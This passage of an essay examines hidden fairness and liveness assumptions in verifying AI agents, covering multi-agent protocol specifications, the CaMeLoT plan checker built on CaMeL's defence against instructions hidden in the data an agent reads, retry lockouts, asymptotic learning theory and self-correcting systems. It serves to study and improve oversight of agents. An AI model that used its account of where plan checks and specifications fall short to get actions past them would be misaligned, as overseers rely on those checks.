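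| Liveness | Every invoked sub-task eventually returns a result | AG(CL.invoke(EE, prot, sub_task) → AF(CL.return_result(sub_task))) |
| Fairness | Calls to other agents are eventually answered | AG(A2A_Call → AF(A2A_Response)) |
| Fairness | Calls to tools are eventually answered | AG(MCP_Call → AF(MCP_Response)) |

If the data agent never answers, its sub-task never returns a result, and two of the safety properties prevent the user from ever getting a response. The host may not start a sub-task until everything that sub-task depends on is complete, so it can't call the planning agent. It also may not respond to the user until it has started every sub-task.

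Both liveness guarantees therefore depend on the fairness properties, which the host can't enforce because the data agent may run on someone else's servers. But Allegrini and colleagues list all four formulas together as properties to verify. They call fairness an "assumption" in one place, but in another they treat the two fairness formulas as a way of verifying that communication stays available under attack, which an assumption can't do.

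The host could enforce a timeout. The text accompanying the formulas counts a timeout as one way for a call to end, but the formulas mention only a response. Model Context Protocol (2026), the specification of the protocol for tools, also allows for missing answers by recommending a timeout on every request.

Even with timeouts, the user may never get a response. If the data sub-task times out and ends in the permanent ERROR state, the planning sub-task can never start, and the host is still not allowed to respond, even to report the failure. The host can respond only if it finds a substitute for the data agent or makes a new plan. To guarantee that the host either succeeds or reports failure, the specification needs an exception that allows failure reports.

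Retries cause a similar problem. One property requires every sub-task to end as completed, cancelled or in permanent error. But a sub-task can keep failing and being retried for as long as the retry policy permits. The text mentions retries running out, but none of the 30 formulas requires them to. A tool that promptly answers every call with an error satisfies both fairness formulas, yet the sub-task may never end. The host's developers can fix this themselves by limiting retries.

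### A response that can come and a response that must come

Allegrini and colleagues also require that it is "always possible" for the host to reply, which they write as EF(Resp_H). This formula is weaker than the wording, because it requires only that some path from the start leads to a reply. The formula for "always possible" is AG EF(Resp_H), which makes a reply an always-reachable goal. The retrying agent's upload shows how the three kinds of promise differ, without any fairness assumption:

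| What can happen | EF done | AG EF done | AF done |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first call always succeeds | true | true | true |
| Any call may fail | true | true | false |
| Any call may fail, and the server may revoke the credential | true | false | false |

By the theorem about always-reachable goals, a finite model that satisfies AG EF done also satisfies AF done under strong fairness of transitions. EF done alone is not enough, because it allows traps, which are states from which done can't be reached.

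### Checking a plan before it runs

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's plan before the agent calls any tool. It extends CaMeL, a Google DeepMind defence against malicious instructions hidden in the data an agent reads. In CaMeL, a language model writes the whole plan as a short program in restricted Python. CaMeLoT turns this program into a finite-state model, which the model checker nuXmv checks against rules written in the temporal logic CTL. If the plan breaks a rule, nuXmv returns an execution path that violates the rule, and the language model tries to repair the plan, up to a fixed number of times.

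Some of the rules are about liveness. AF(done) requires the plan to finish. Two others come from a test in which the agent handles alerts about possible break-ins to a company's computers:

- **The agent must isolate the affected computer:** AF(call_isolate_host)
- **It must resolve or escalate every ticket it creates:** AG(call_create_incident_ticket → AF(call_resolve_incident ∨ call_escalate_to_ir_team))

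The test used a safe plan and seven unsafe variants, each written by hand to break one rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught only one. Nikolaou and colleagues expected this, since they chose rules that CaMeL's checks on individual calls can't express. CaMeLoT also caught four unsafe plans that a language model wrote.

These results show that the checker finds missing and misplaced calls. They provide little evidence about endless runs, because the safe plan is a sequence of eight calls with no loop. In such a plan, "eventually" means "before the last line", so no fairness assumption is needed.

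CaMeLoT does not model how many times a loop runs and lets each pass either continue or exit. Suppose a plan scans each email in a list and then isolates a computer. The real loop ends when the list does, but CaMeLoT's model also contains a path that scans forever. On that path the agent never isolates the computer or finishes, so AF(call_isolate_host) and AF(done) are both false. The checker would reject a good plan and send it back to the language model for repair.

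The usual remedy is a fairness constraint that makes the checker ignore paths on which the program never leaves the loop. Nikolaou and colleagues mention no such constraint, though they acknowledge that their treatment of loops may block safe plans. The constraint would be easy to justify here, since CaMeL's restricted Python excludes arbitrary "while" loops and the endless path exists only because the model omits the list's length. Someone can check the assumption by reading the code, as with Padovani and Zavattaro's server.

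A rule that requires only a reachable call passes despite the loop, which is sometimes what the user wants. In one example, a user asks the agent to check recent bank transactions and change the password if anything looks suspicious. The system translates this into

AG(call_get_most_recent_transactions → EF(call_update_password))

The rule rightly doesn't require a password change every time. But the model omits the conditions of "if" statements, so a plan that changes the password only under a condition that never holds would also pass.

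Finally, the model treats tools as black boxes. It moves to the next line after every call, which assumes that the call returns. It also records only that the agent called isolate_host, not whether the computer was isolated. A verified plan can therefore run to the end and leave the computer connected.

*Soteria* (2026), which also checks plans in advance, can narrow this gap with rules about follow-up actions, such as requiring an agent that writes a file to read it back afterwards. The system checks that the follow-up occurs on every path that completes the task, and checks for anything outstanding at completion. "Eventually" therefore means "by the time the task ends", and the final check doesn't run if the task never ends. The survey by Dantas and colleagues makes a similar simplification by defining a plan as a finite sequence of actions, which excludes an agent that retries forever.

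### An inventory of hidden assumptions

Much of what an agent's specification takes for granted falls under five assumptions, which are the responsibility of different people.

| Assumption | Who can make it true |
|---|---|
| The tool answers | The tool's operator, though the agent's developers can set a timeout instead |
| The orchestrator resumes the agent | The orchestrator's developers |
| The person approves | That person |
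| The agent's notes survive | The developers of the software that manages the agent's context |
| The service recovers | The service's operator, together with everyone who sends it requests |

**The tool answers.** In *RECEIPT*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the term "return assumption" for the belief that every tool call returns within a bounded time with its action finished. They tested it on commands that stop to ask for input, such as confirmation, when nobody is there to reply. With an open terminal, 123 of 125 invocations hung. Closing the input reduced this to 14 of 156, but another 18 invocations reported success without doing what the command asked. For example, a Docker command for deleting unused data deleted nothing. Seven of the eight agent harnesses they tested (programs that run an agent's commands) close the input when no terminal is attached.

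A call that times out may still have done its work, as when an upload succeeds but its confirmation is lost, so a retry risks repeating the work. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) treats a retry as justified if the first call demonstrably did nothing or if the server guarantees that it will recognise repeats by a key. In the second case, the agent has to reuse the right key. In one test, GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called an extra key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time.

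**The orchestrator resumes the agent.** Allegrini and colleagues require a waiting sub-task to eventually become ready once its dependencies are complete. This is a fairness requirement on the host's own scheduler, so the host's developers can meet it, for example with a first-come, first-served queue. An agent that waits for a long build also needs the orchestrator to keep the build running. Yang and colleagues found that when a Claude Code sub-agent started a process in background mode, the harness ended the process as soon as the sub-agent returned, so an agent waiting for that process to write a file could wait forever.

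**The person approves.** *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 600 rejected pull requests (proposed code changes) that agents had submitted. No person had meaningfully reviewed 228 of them, or 38%. The sample contains only rejected changes, so it doesn't show how often people ignore agents' work in general, but an agent waiting for a meaningful review in those 228 cases would not have received one. A specification can't safely make the fairness assumption that a reviewer will eventually respond, because the reviewer may never do so.

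Specifications can also count a request for approval as approval. CaMeLoT's rule for "human approval before strong action" checks only that the agent has called request_ir_approval. In the safe plan, the next line isolates the computer without checking the reply. This is harmless if the tool returns only after someone approves, but the rule does not require that.

**The agent's notes survive.** When a long session fills a model's context, many systems replace the earlier text with a summary, which is called compaction. In the sessions that *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) analysed, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. The agent can then finish the task but break a safety requirement that is missing from the summary. Forced compaction barely changed the benchmark scores of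 models with very long contexts, so a test of task completion could miss the problem. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) proposes extracting such constraints and storing them separately from the summary. A retry limit and the count of attempts should also be stored outside the agent's notes, because compaction may remove them.

**The service recovers.** So far, the server has been the cause of the run that fails forever, but an agent's own retries can also keep a service from recovering.

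### Agents that make their own assumptions false

A specification of the form "if the assumption holds, the goal is met" is true whenever the assumption is false, so a system can satisfy it by making the assumption false. Similarly, a gate (a separate check on finished work) passes when it has nothing to check.

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example with two robots in a small maze. The first must keep visiting two opposite corners, and the designer assumes that the other will keep visiting the remaining two. They share a narrow passage, so the first robot can reach its goal only if the other keeps moving out of the way. A program called slugs generated a strategy for the first robot from this specification. The robot waits for the other to leave one of its corners, moves into that corner and stays there forever. The first robot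 never completes its own rounds, but the strategy is formally correct because the other robot can't complete its rounds either, which makes the assumption false.

Majumdar and colleagues rule out such strategies by requiring that, after any finite part of a run, the environment can still behave as the designer assumed. This is the feasibility test for fairness assumptions, applied to the environment and a particular strategy together. In the maze, the robot must therefore leave the corner free.

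An agent can accidentally keep itself blocked by a rate limit. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* explains that unsuccessful requests count towards per-minute limits, so constant resending can prolong the problem. Suppose a provider accepts a request only if it has received fewer than ten in the previous 60 seconds, including those it rejected, and another program has just used up the limit. If our agent retries every five seconds, it makes 11 attempts in the next 55 seconds, all rejected. After a minute the other program's requests no longer count, but the agent's 11 do, so the provider rejects the next attempt and every later one. An agent that waited a full minute would succeed on its next call.

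The agent still satisfies "if the provider keeps having room, the upload completes", because its retries ensure that the provider never has room. Strong fairness doesn't rule out this run, since success never becomes possible. If the model also lets the agent pause for a minute, "done" stays reachable, and strong fairness of transitions would guarantee the upload. But that proof assumes the agent eventually pauses, which its code never does.

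Developers can test a specification for this loophole. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) do so when generating controllers for robots that must cope with failed actions. They replace the controller's goal with an impossible one and check whether the controller can still satisfy the specification. If it can, it must be breaking an assumption, and their software can identify which assumptions are responsible. The rate-limit specification fails this test because the agent can lock itself out.

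Conner and colleagues also check each finished controller for traps. One of their retry specifications assumes that action outcomes are fair. Combined with a record of unfinished actions, it sometimes produced controllers that satisfied the specification but entered cycles from which the robot could no longer reach its goal.

Real services can lock up in this way. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a test with 100 simultaneous conversations in which retries at fixed intervals permanently locked out a backup provider. Waiting longer after each failure, with some randomness, solved the problem. Pandey and Singh, who work for a company that makes this kind of routing software, call the remedy "necessary and sufficient". The test supports only the claim that it was sufficient in that case, and waiting for the time the provider specifies might also work.

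Many clients can also prevent recovery together, even if each one limits its retries. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, sent calls to a language model at 60% of its server's capacity, except during a 107-second surge at 2.7 times capacity. Clients gave up on an attempt after 120 seconds. Without retries, service returned to normal eight to nine minutes after the surge. When clients retried up to three times, no call that arrived in the 12 minutes after the surge succeeded. Four attempts per call at 60% of capacity make 2.4 times capacity, so the retries alone could keep the server overloaded.

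Every client in this experiment stopped after at most four attempts, so each met its guarantee to finish by a deadline. These limits on individual clients did not guarantee that the service would recover. Cancelling abandoned attempts didn't restore service in any run either.

Two controls restored it without cancellation, both in a proxy between the clients and the server. One limited retries to 10% of first attempts, which left many calls from the surge unanswered. The other attached each retry to the work already under way for the same call, and every call from the surge onwards was answered, though sometimes late.

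## Theories of ideal agents that promise success in the limit

Theorists have proved that some idealised learning agents come to act as well as possible. Many of these results concern the limit, where the agent's estimates, conduct or beliefs approach the best possible over an endless run. In temporal notation, such results have the form FG(error < ε) for every positive ε, because the error eventually drops below any such threshold and stays there.

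A guarantee of this form is a liveness property. Replacing the first billion errors in a run with any other numbers doesn't change the limit. Without a convergence rate, the guarantee therefore puts no bound on the agent's errors during a one-year run, and proving a rate takes extra assumptions.

### Trying everything infinitely often

Q-learning is a method by which an agent learns from rewards which action is best in each state. The agent keeps a table with one number, Q(x, a), for each state x and action a. The number estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in state x and acts optimally from then on. Rewards that are s steps away count for less by a factor of γˢ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. When the agent tries a in x, receives reward r and arrives in state y, it updates the entry:

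Q(x, a) ← (1 − α) Q(x, a) + α (r + γ max_b Q(y, b))

The learning rate α sets the weight of the new evidence.

Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that, in a world with finitely many states and actions, the algorithm's estimate of each action's value in each state converges to the correct value with probability 1. The proof requires bounded rewards and, for each estimate, learning rates whose sum is infinite but whose squares have a finite sum, such as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The condition they describe as most important is that the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often.

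Their proof explains this by treating each experience as a card and the growing deck as an imitation of the world. The table always contains exactly the right values for the imitation. As cards accumulate for every state and action, the imitation approaches the real world, so the table's values approach the right values for the real world. If the agent tries some action only five times, the deck will only ever have five cards for it, and they may be misleading.

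Suppose an agent can upload files through server A, which accepts 20% of them, or server B, which accepts 30%. It tries each once and from then on uses whichever has the higher observed success rate. With probability 14%, A accepts the first file and B rejects it. The agent then never tries B again, because A's observed rate stays above 0 and B's stays at 0. Developers can prevent this by having the agent choose at random on, say, 5% of its steps. They can make this premise true themselves, which they can't do with an assumption about how a server behaves. But the theorem covers only the table, and the agent still acts at random 5% of the time.

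The condition has the form GF tries(x, a). It is stronger than strong fairness and resembles impartiality, which Lehmann and colleagues rejected. In a world with traps, there may be no single continuous run that satisfies it. Watkins and Dayan avoid this difficulty by letting each experience start in any state, regardless of where the previous one ended. A simulator can provide such restarts, but an agent that has deleted the only copy of a file can't return to the state before the deletion.

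To calculate a convergence rate, we need to know how frequently the agent tries each action, not just that it tries each one infinitely often. When Szepesvari studied how fast Q-learning converges, he assumed that each step's state-action pair is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. A pair with probability 0.001 then comes up about 1,000 times in a million steps.

### Learning where mistakes may be permanent

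*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that may never see the same state twice. The agent starts with a list of possible environments, such as every environment a computer could simulate, and gives each a positive probability. It picks one at random according to these probabilities, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then picks again using probabilities updated on what it has seen.

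If the true environment is on the list, the expected gap between the agent's value and the best achievable value approaches 0. The random picks serve as a fairness assumption, because the probability of the true environment doesn't shrink to 0 and so the agent keeps picking it.

But "best achievable" means best from the agent's current position. Suppose the agent earns one point for each daily report it uploads, and on day 10 it does something that makes the server permanently revoke its credential. From then on every policy earns nothing, so the agent counts as optimal. Regret, a stricter measure, compares the agent's total reward with what the best policy would have earned from the start, and here it grows by one point a day forever.

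Leike and colleagues proved that average regret per step approaches 0 if the environment is recoverable. An environment is recoverable if an agent that acts as badly as possible for t steps and then switches to the optimal policy ends up almost as well placed as one that was optimal throughout, with the difference vanishing as t grows. They consider this assumption unavoidable. It is especially demanding when the discount factor is constant, because the agent then looks a fixed distance ahead and the environment must allow ever faster recovery.

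Neither result includes a convergence rate, and Leike and colleagues think that one is probably impossible for so large a class of environments. In one of their examples, there are 1,001 levers. The first always gives 0.99 points, one of the others always gives 1, and the rest give nothing. If the agent tests one lever per step, it wastes about 500 pulls on average before it finds the best one. Always pulling the first lever loses only 0.01 points per pull, so after 1,000 pulls this strategy has lost 10 points and the agent has lost about 500. The agent is optimal in the limit, but it catches up only after about 50,000 pulls.

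Exploring can also be dangerous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider agents whose gap to the best achievable value vanishes with probability 1 in every computable environment. They call an event accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan would cause the event with at least a fixed probability ε. Their theorem is that every event either happens or stops being accessible in this sense. They assume that the real environment never offers near-perfect rewards forever, and argue roughly as follows:

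1. Suppose the agent tries some plan only finitely many times, although the situation for trying it keeps recurring.
2. Imagine an environment that is identical to the real one until the agent tries the plan once more, and then gives perfect rewards forever. Nothing the agent has seen contradicts it.
3. In that environment, the agent passes up perfect rewards again and again, so its gap doesn't vanish. This contradicts the requirement that it vanish in every computable environment.
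4. The agent therefore tries every such plan infinitely often. Each try that doesn't overlap with another has at least a probability ε of causing the event, so the event eventually happens.

The theorem resembles strong fairness, since an event that keeps being accessible must happen. But this conclusion follows from the agent's optimality, and it applies to disasters as well as goals. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", the paper's term for no longer being able to cause its own destruction.

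That second outcome may be harmless for a particular disaster. If developers permanently remove an agent's permission to delete a database, deletion becomes inaccessible and the theorem holds without damage. Cohen and colleagues accept that a chess program can be unable to destroy itself without being incapacitated, but they argue that an advanced agent acting in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability before it could no longer destroy itself.

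An agent can also give up on optimality in the limit. In one example, a safe action always pays 0.5, and a risky one pays nothing until some unknown time, after which it pays 1. The agent initially assigns a probability of one half to that time never coming. If it tries the risky action at step 100 and gets nothing, this probability rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, less than the safe 0.5, so an agent that maximises expected reward never tries again. It may miss the higher reward forever, but it also avoids the risk of further tries.

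Much research on learning agents assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which means an agent can recover from any mistake. Cohen and colleagues object that this assumption does not make real environments any less dangerous. An algorithm that assumes the wrong kind of random noise may do only slightly worse in practice, but one that assumes every mistake is reversible may fail catastrophically.

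### What finite guarantees assume instead

Leike and colleagues cite a lower bound on regret of order √(DSAT) after T steps in a world with S states and A actions. The diameter D is the expected number of steps that the best policy needs to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. With D = 50, S = 100 and A = 10, and ignoring constant factors, the worst-case average loss per step is at least 0.22 after a million steps and 0.022 after a hundred million. The diameter quantifies the claim that every state stays reachable, and a trap makes it infinite.

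For some goals, no finite amount of practice is enough. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, describe an agent that starts in state g and must eventually reach state h. In g, one of its two actions leads to h with probability p, and the other leads to a trap with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays in g. It doesn't know which action is which. It can practise for N steps, restarting whenever it likes, and must then choose a policy. If it always takes the right action, it reaches h with probability 1, and if it always takes the wrong one, it ends in the trap with probability 1.

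If the agent never leaves g during practice, it can only guess. The chance that it leaves at least once is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. To choose a near-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever action is the right one, it needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, that is at least 16 steps if p is 0.1, 1,609 if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. An agent that doesn't know p can't tell when it has practised enough.

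Yang and colleagues extend this argument to every temporal-logic goal that has no fixed horizon. A goal has a fixed horizon if, for some fixed number H, the first H states of any run determine whether the run meets the goal. For these goals, and only these, a method can guarantee a near-optimal policy in every finite environment from a number of samples that depends only on the environment's size and the required accuracy and confidence. Neither "eventually reach h" nor the safety property "never enter the trap" has a fixed horizon. In their experiments with several published algorithms, the number of samples needed rose steeply as the relevant probabilities fell.

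A goal with a deadline passes the test. Suppose the goal is to reach h within 100 steps and p is one in a million. The right action succeeds about 0.01% of the time and the wrong one never does, so a wrong guess barely lowers the chance of success. If p is large enough for the choice to matter, the agent will probably learn which action is right through practice. But the guarantee is only that the agent does nearly as well as possible, and when p is one in a million, even the best policy almost always fails.

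*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a related impossibility result that also covers maximising average reward over an endless run.

More knowledge of the environment can make these goals learnable. Yang and colleagues mention an algorithm that works if someone states the smallest transition probability in advance. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) uses the "ε-recurrence time", roughly how long a finite run takes to show the recurring behaviour of an infinite one. Its algorithm needs a number of samples polynomial in this time, the size of the environment, and the required accuracy and confidence. Both approaches replace an assumption like fairness with a number, and their guarantees depend on that number being right.

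Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration, the dangerous part of learning, to a mentor. It asks the mentor to explore more often when it expects to learn more. Mentee is guaranteed to perform at least as well as the mentor and to stop asking for help, but only in the limit. Its safety also depends on the assumption that the mentor won't cause the disasters the developers fear. Cohen and colleagues also describe work by Kosoy on finite worlds, where total regret stays finite if the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action.

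*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) aims for an agent that avoids catastrophe nearly as well as its mentor. The paper requires the agent's total loss to approach 0 as the length of the run increases, because the total can grow even when the average loss approaches 0.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent do nothing when an input looks unfamiliar. Average regret approaches 0 if inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. No method can achieve this if every input is far from anything familiar, because the agent then has no safe way to explore. The approach also works only if doing nothing is safe, which it isn't for an agent that has to respond to a break-in, for example.

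### The procrastination paradox

An agent that reasons about its own future can postpone a task forever. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, discuss a paradox that Eliezer Yudkowsky described in a 2013 report. An agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and waiting leaves everything unchanged, including the agent's program. It presses by default and may wait only if it can prove that waiting is at least as good. It reasons as follows:

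1. If it waits, a successor with the same program will face the same choice at the next step.
2. That successor will either press the button or wait.
3. If the successor waits, it will have proved that someone still presses the button eventually.
4. Whatever the successor proves is true.
5. In both cases someone presses the button, so waiting is as good as pressing now.

The agent therefore waits. So does every successor, for the same reason, and the button stays unpressed forever.

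No action in this run is a detectable mistake, because after every wait the next agent could still press the button. Even weak fairness rules out this run, so anyone who assumed weak fairness could prove that someone presses the button, although the agents' program ensures that nobody does.

The error is in the trust that step 4 requires. Each proof relies on the next agent's proof, and the chain has no end. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves "if this statement is provable in this theory, then it is true" also proves the statement. A theory that proves this implication for every statement therefore proves every statement, including false ones.

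If the agent uses ZFC, the standard foundation for mathematics, it can't carry out step 4. It can't justify waiting, so it presses the button. But it also can't justify replacing itself with an obviously safe successor that reasons the same way. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle.

A decreasing counter removes the paradox. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each theory Tₙ₊₁ add the principle that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can wait if its successor uses T₆, and so on down. The agent that uses T₀ can't justify waiting, so one of the agents presses the button after at most seven waits. Every wait lowers the index, just as every step lowers the rank in a termination proof. This is enough for a single button, but Fallenstein and Soares consider it unsatisfactory in general, because such an agent could justify only seven changes to its own program.

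A deadline also means that each agent needs to trust only a finite chain of successors. If someone must press the button by step 10, the agent at step 10 can't leave the job to a later one. The agent at step 9 may wait because it can work out that the next agent will press the button, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier agent. A monitor would also detect a failure at step 10.

Another remedy is to limit what the agents trust each other about. Fallenstein had shown that there is an infinite sequence of true theories in which each trusts the next, but only about statements that something checkable holds at all times, such as "the agent has not destroyed the world by time t". Agents that use these theories can keep replacing themselves while preserving a safety property. "Someone presses the button at some time" doesn't have this form, so the agents can't use this trust to justify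 waiting.

This approach also works for goals that discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards after the first 44 steps carry less than 1% of the total weight, so they can't make up for an unlimited delay.

Fallenstein and Soares acknowledge that formal proof isn't a realistic way to reason about the physical world, but note that a system based on probabilities has nearly the same problem. An ordinary agent could behave similarly without proving anything. If it ends each session by leaving a task for the next session, the task may never get done unless a count of postponements carries over between sessions.

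### Accurate beliefs at an unknown time

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The reasoner updates its prices every day as a process gradually lists theorems. It is a "logical inductor" if no trader whose strategy can be generated in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

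*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains why each price must then settle down. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high, gaining at least 20 cents per share each time. In the limit, the price is $1 for theorems and $0 for refutable statements. The premise that resembles fairness is that the process eventually lists every theorem.

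The definition of a logical inductor rules out only unlimited profits. A reasoner can set absurd prices for the first million days and still qualify, because changing the prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether it meets the definition.

Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that no program can calculate in general how long a price takes to settle. If a program could name, for any statement and any margin of error, a day after which the price stays within that margin of its final value, we could apply it to the statement "P halts" to solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether an arbitrary program P ever stops.

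- If P halts, running it will eventually show this.
- If P never halts, the statement is not a theorem, and a logical inductor's final price for it is below $1. By computing that price more and more precisely, we would eventually see that it is below $1.

Doing both at once would settle the question for every P, which Alan Turing proved that no program can do.

Garrabrant and colleagues write that their guarantees hold only in the limit or with "poor convergence bounds", and they call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The theory is still valuable as a definition, because a single condition implies many of the properties that people want from good reasoning. A logical inductor can also learn a pattern long before it could check each case. For example, if no efficient method predicts the distant digits of π, it gives a probability of about 10% to the claim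 that a particular distant digit is 7. But this is guaranteed only for digits far enough along, and there is no general way to compute how far.

### Systems that return to a correct state

Dijkstra (1974), in *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control*, gave an exact definition of a system that corrects itself. Some of its states are "legitimate", and the system must have two properties:

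- **Convergence.** From any starting state, it reaches a legitimate state after finitely many moves.
- **Closure.** Every move from a legitimate state leads to another legitimate state.

In temporal notation, the system satisfies F legitimate from every state, meaning that it eventually reaches a legitimate state. Closure keeps it in legitimate states from then on, so it also satisfies FG legitimate. The distributed designs that Dijkstra knew of lacked convergence, so they could, and usually did, remain in illegitimate states forever after an error.

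One of his solutions is a ring of machines numbered from 0 to N. Each stores a whole number from 0 to K − 1, where K is greater than N, and sees only its own number and its left-hand neighbour's. Machine 0's left-hand neighbour is machine N. The machines follow two rules:

- Machine 0 may move if its number equals its neighbour's. It then adds 1 to its own number, going back to 0 after K − 1.
- Any other machine may move if its number differs from its neighbour's. It then copies the neighbour's number.

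A state is legitimate if exactly one machine may move. Permission to move then travels around the ring and could, for example, control access to a shared file. The table shows four machines with K = 4 recovering from an error that scrambled their numbers.

| Event | Numbers of machines 0, 1, 2, 3 | Machines that may move |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2, 0, 3, 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Machine 3 copies 3 | 2, 0, 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
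| Machine 2 copies 0 | 2, 0, 0, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Machine 3 copies 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |

Dijkstra left out the proof, but it can be sketched briefly. The other machines can only copy, so they run out of moves unless machine 0 keeps adding new numbers. Because K is greater than N, some number is missing from the other N machines, and machine 0 eventually reaches it. Machine 0 can't move again until that number has passed through every other machine. By then all the numbers are equal, and only machine 0 may move.

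Dijkstra's scheduler, which he called a "central daemon", picks one machine at a time from those that may move. It can pick them in any order and may ignore a machine for as long as another can move. The guarantee therefore needs progress but not fairness, which fits Dijkstra's later objection to fairness. Because this ring has only 4⁴ = 256 states and needs no fairness assumption, it is also guaranteed to recover in fewer than 256 moves.

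The guarantee also assumes that the scheduler moves only one machine at a time, since Dijkstra set simultaneous moves aside. Errors may change the stored numbers but not the rules, and they must stop long enough for the ring to recover. No machine can report that the ring has recovered, because each reads only two numbers, which don't show whether other machines may move too.

To show that an AI agent corrects its own mistakes in this sense, developers would first have to define which states of its work are correct. They would then have to rule out traps, such as the deletion of a file with no backup, and show that the agent returns to a correct state from every other error. Closure is a separate requirement, because an agent that repairs every wrong answer may also change right answers to wrong ones. Dijkstra's machines satisfy closure because every move their rules allow from a correct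 state leads to another correct state. A language model that reviews its own correct answer has no such rule, so only experiments can show how often it keeps the answer.

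## Whether language-model agents succeed by retrying or by correcting themselves

A language-model agent that gets something wrong can still finish the task by making a fresh attempt or by finding and repairing the mistake in its existing work. Retrying finishes every task with probability 1 only under premises like those of the 4/δ theorem, the most important being that every task has some chance of success on each attempt. Self-correction requires the agent to get from a wrong state to a correct one and then stay there, which are the two properties of Dijkstra's ring. Researchers have tested both sets of premises on real models.

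### Repeated attempts at the same task

Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a 0.5 chance of success per attempt and the other half have no chance. The average chance is 0.25. If every task had that chance, ten independent attempts would solve 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%, of the tasks. The agent actually solves about 50%, because ten attempts solve almost all of the first half and none of the second.

A developer who makes one attempt per task can't distinguish these cases, since both give a success rate of 25%. A second attempt at each task would distinguish them. If every task has a 0.25 chance of success, both attempts succeed on about 6% of tasks, compared with 12.5% in the mixed case.

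In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues measured how the share of problems solved grows with the number of attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250. If every issue had a 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, ten attempts would solve 82% of them and 250 would solve practically all, but 44% remained unsolved after 250.

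They found that curves of this kind often follow a power law, in which the negative logarithm of the share solved shrinks by a fixed factor each time the number of attempts grows tenfold. A power law fitted to the two SWE-bench results gives about 70% solved after 2,500 attempts and 90% only after roughly 870,000. The curve is not reliable that far out, and current models solve far more of these issues at the first attempt, but it shows how little a large number of retries may help.

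Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) examined the cause of this slow growth in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. On a single problem with a constant chance p of success, the chance that k attempts all fail falls exponentially with k. The average of this chance over many problems falls much more slowly if enough of them have a p close to 0. For example, if p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average is 1/(k + 1).

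With this mix, if a randomly chosen problem has resisted k − 1 attempts, the next attempt has a 1/(k + 1) chance of solving it. Eventual success is certain, but the expected number of attempts is infinite. The chance shrinks because the problems that remain unsolved are harder on average. The model hasn't become worse at anything, and its chance of solving any particular problem stays the same.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has newer evidence that failures concentrate on particular tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, a model from 2025, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs an agent six times on each task. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would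 have had the same result on only about 3% of the tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across METR's data. All of an agent's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. Six failures don't prove that an agent can't do a task, but agreement this strong means that the average success rate is a poor guide to whether another attempt will succeed.

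Retrying also requires a way to recognise a success. Brown and colleagues note that extra attempts translate directly into better performance in fields such as coding and formal proof, where a program can verify the answer. In other fields, someone has to pick out the good attempt. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models score philosophical arguments and found the models worse at this than people. An agent with that weakness may produce a good argument in one attempt but submit a worse one from another.

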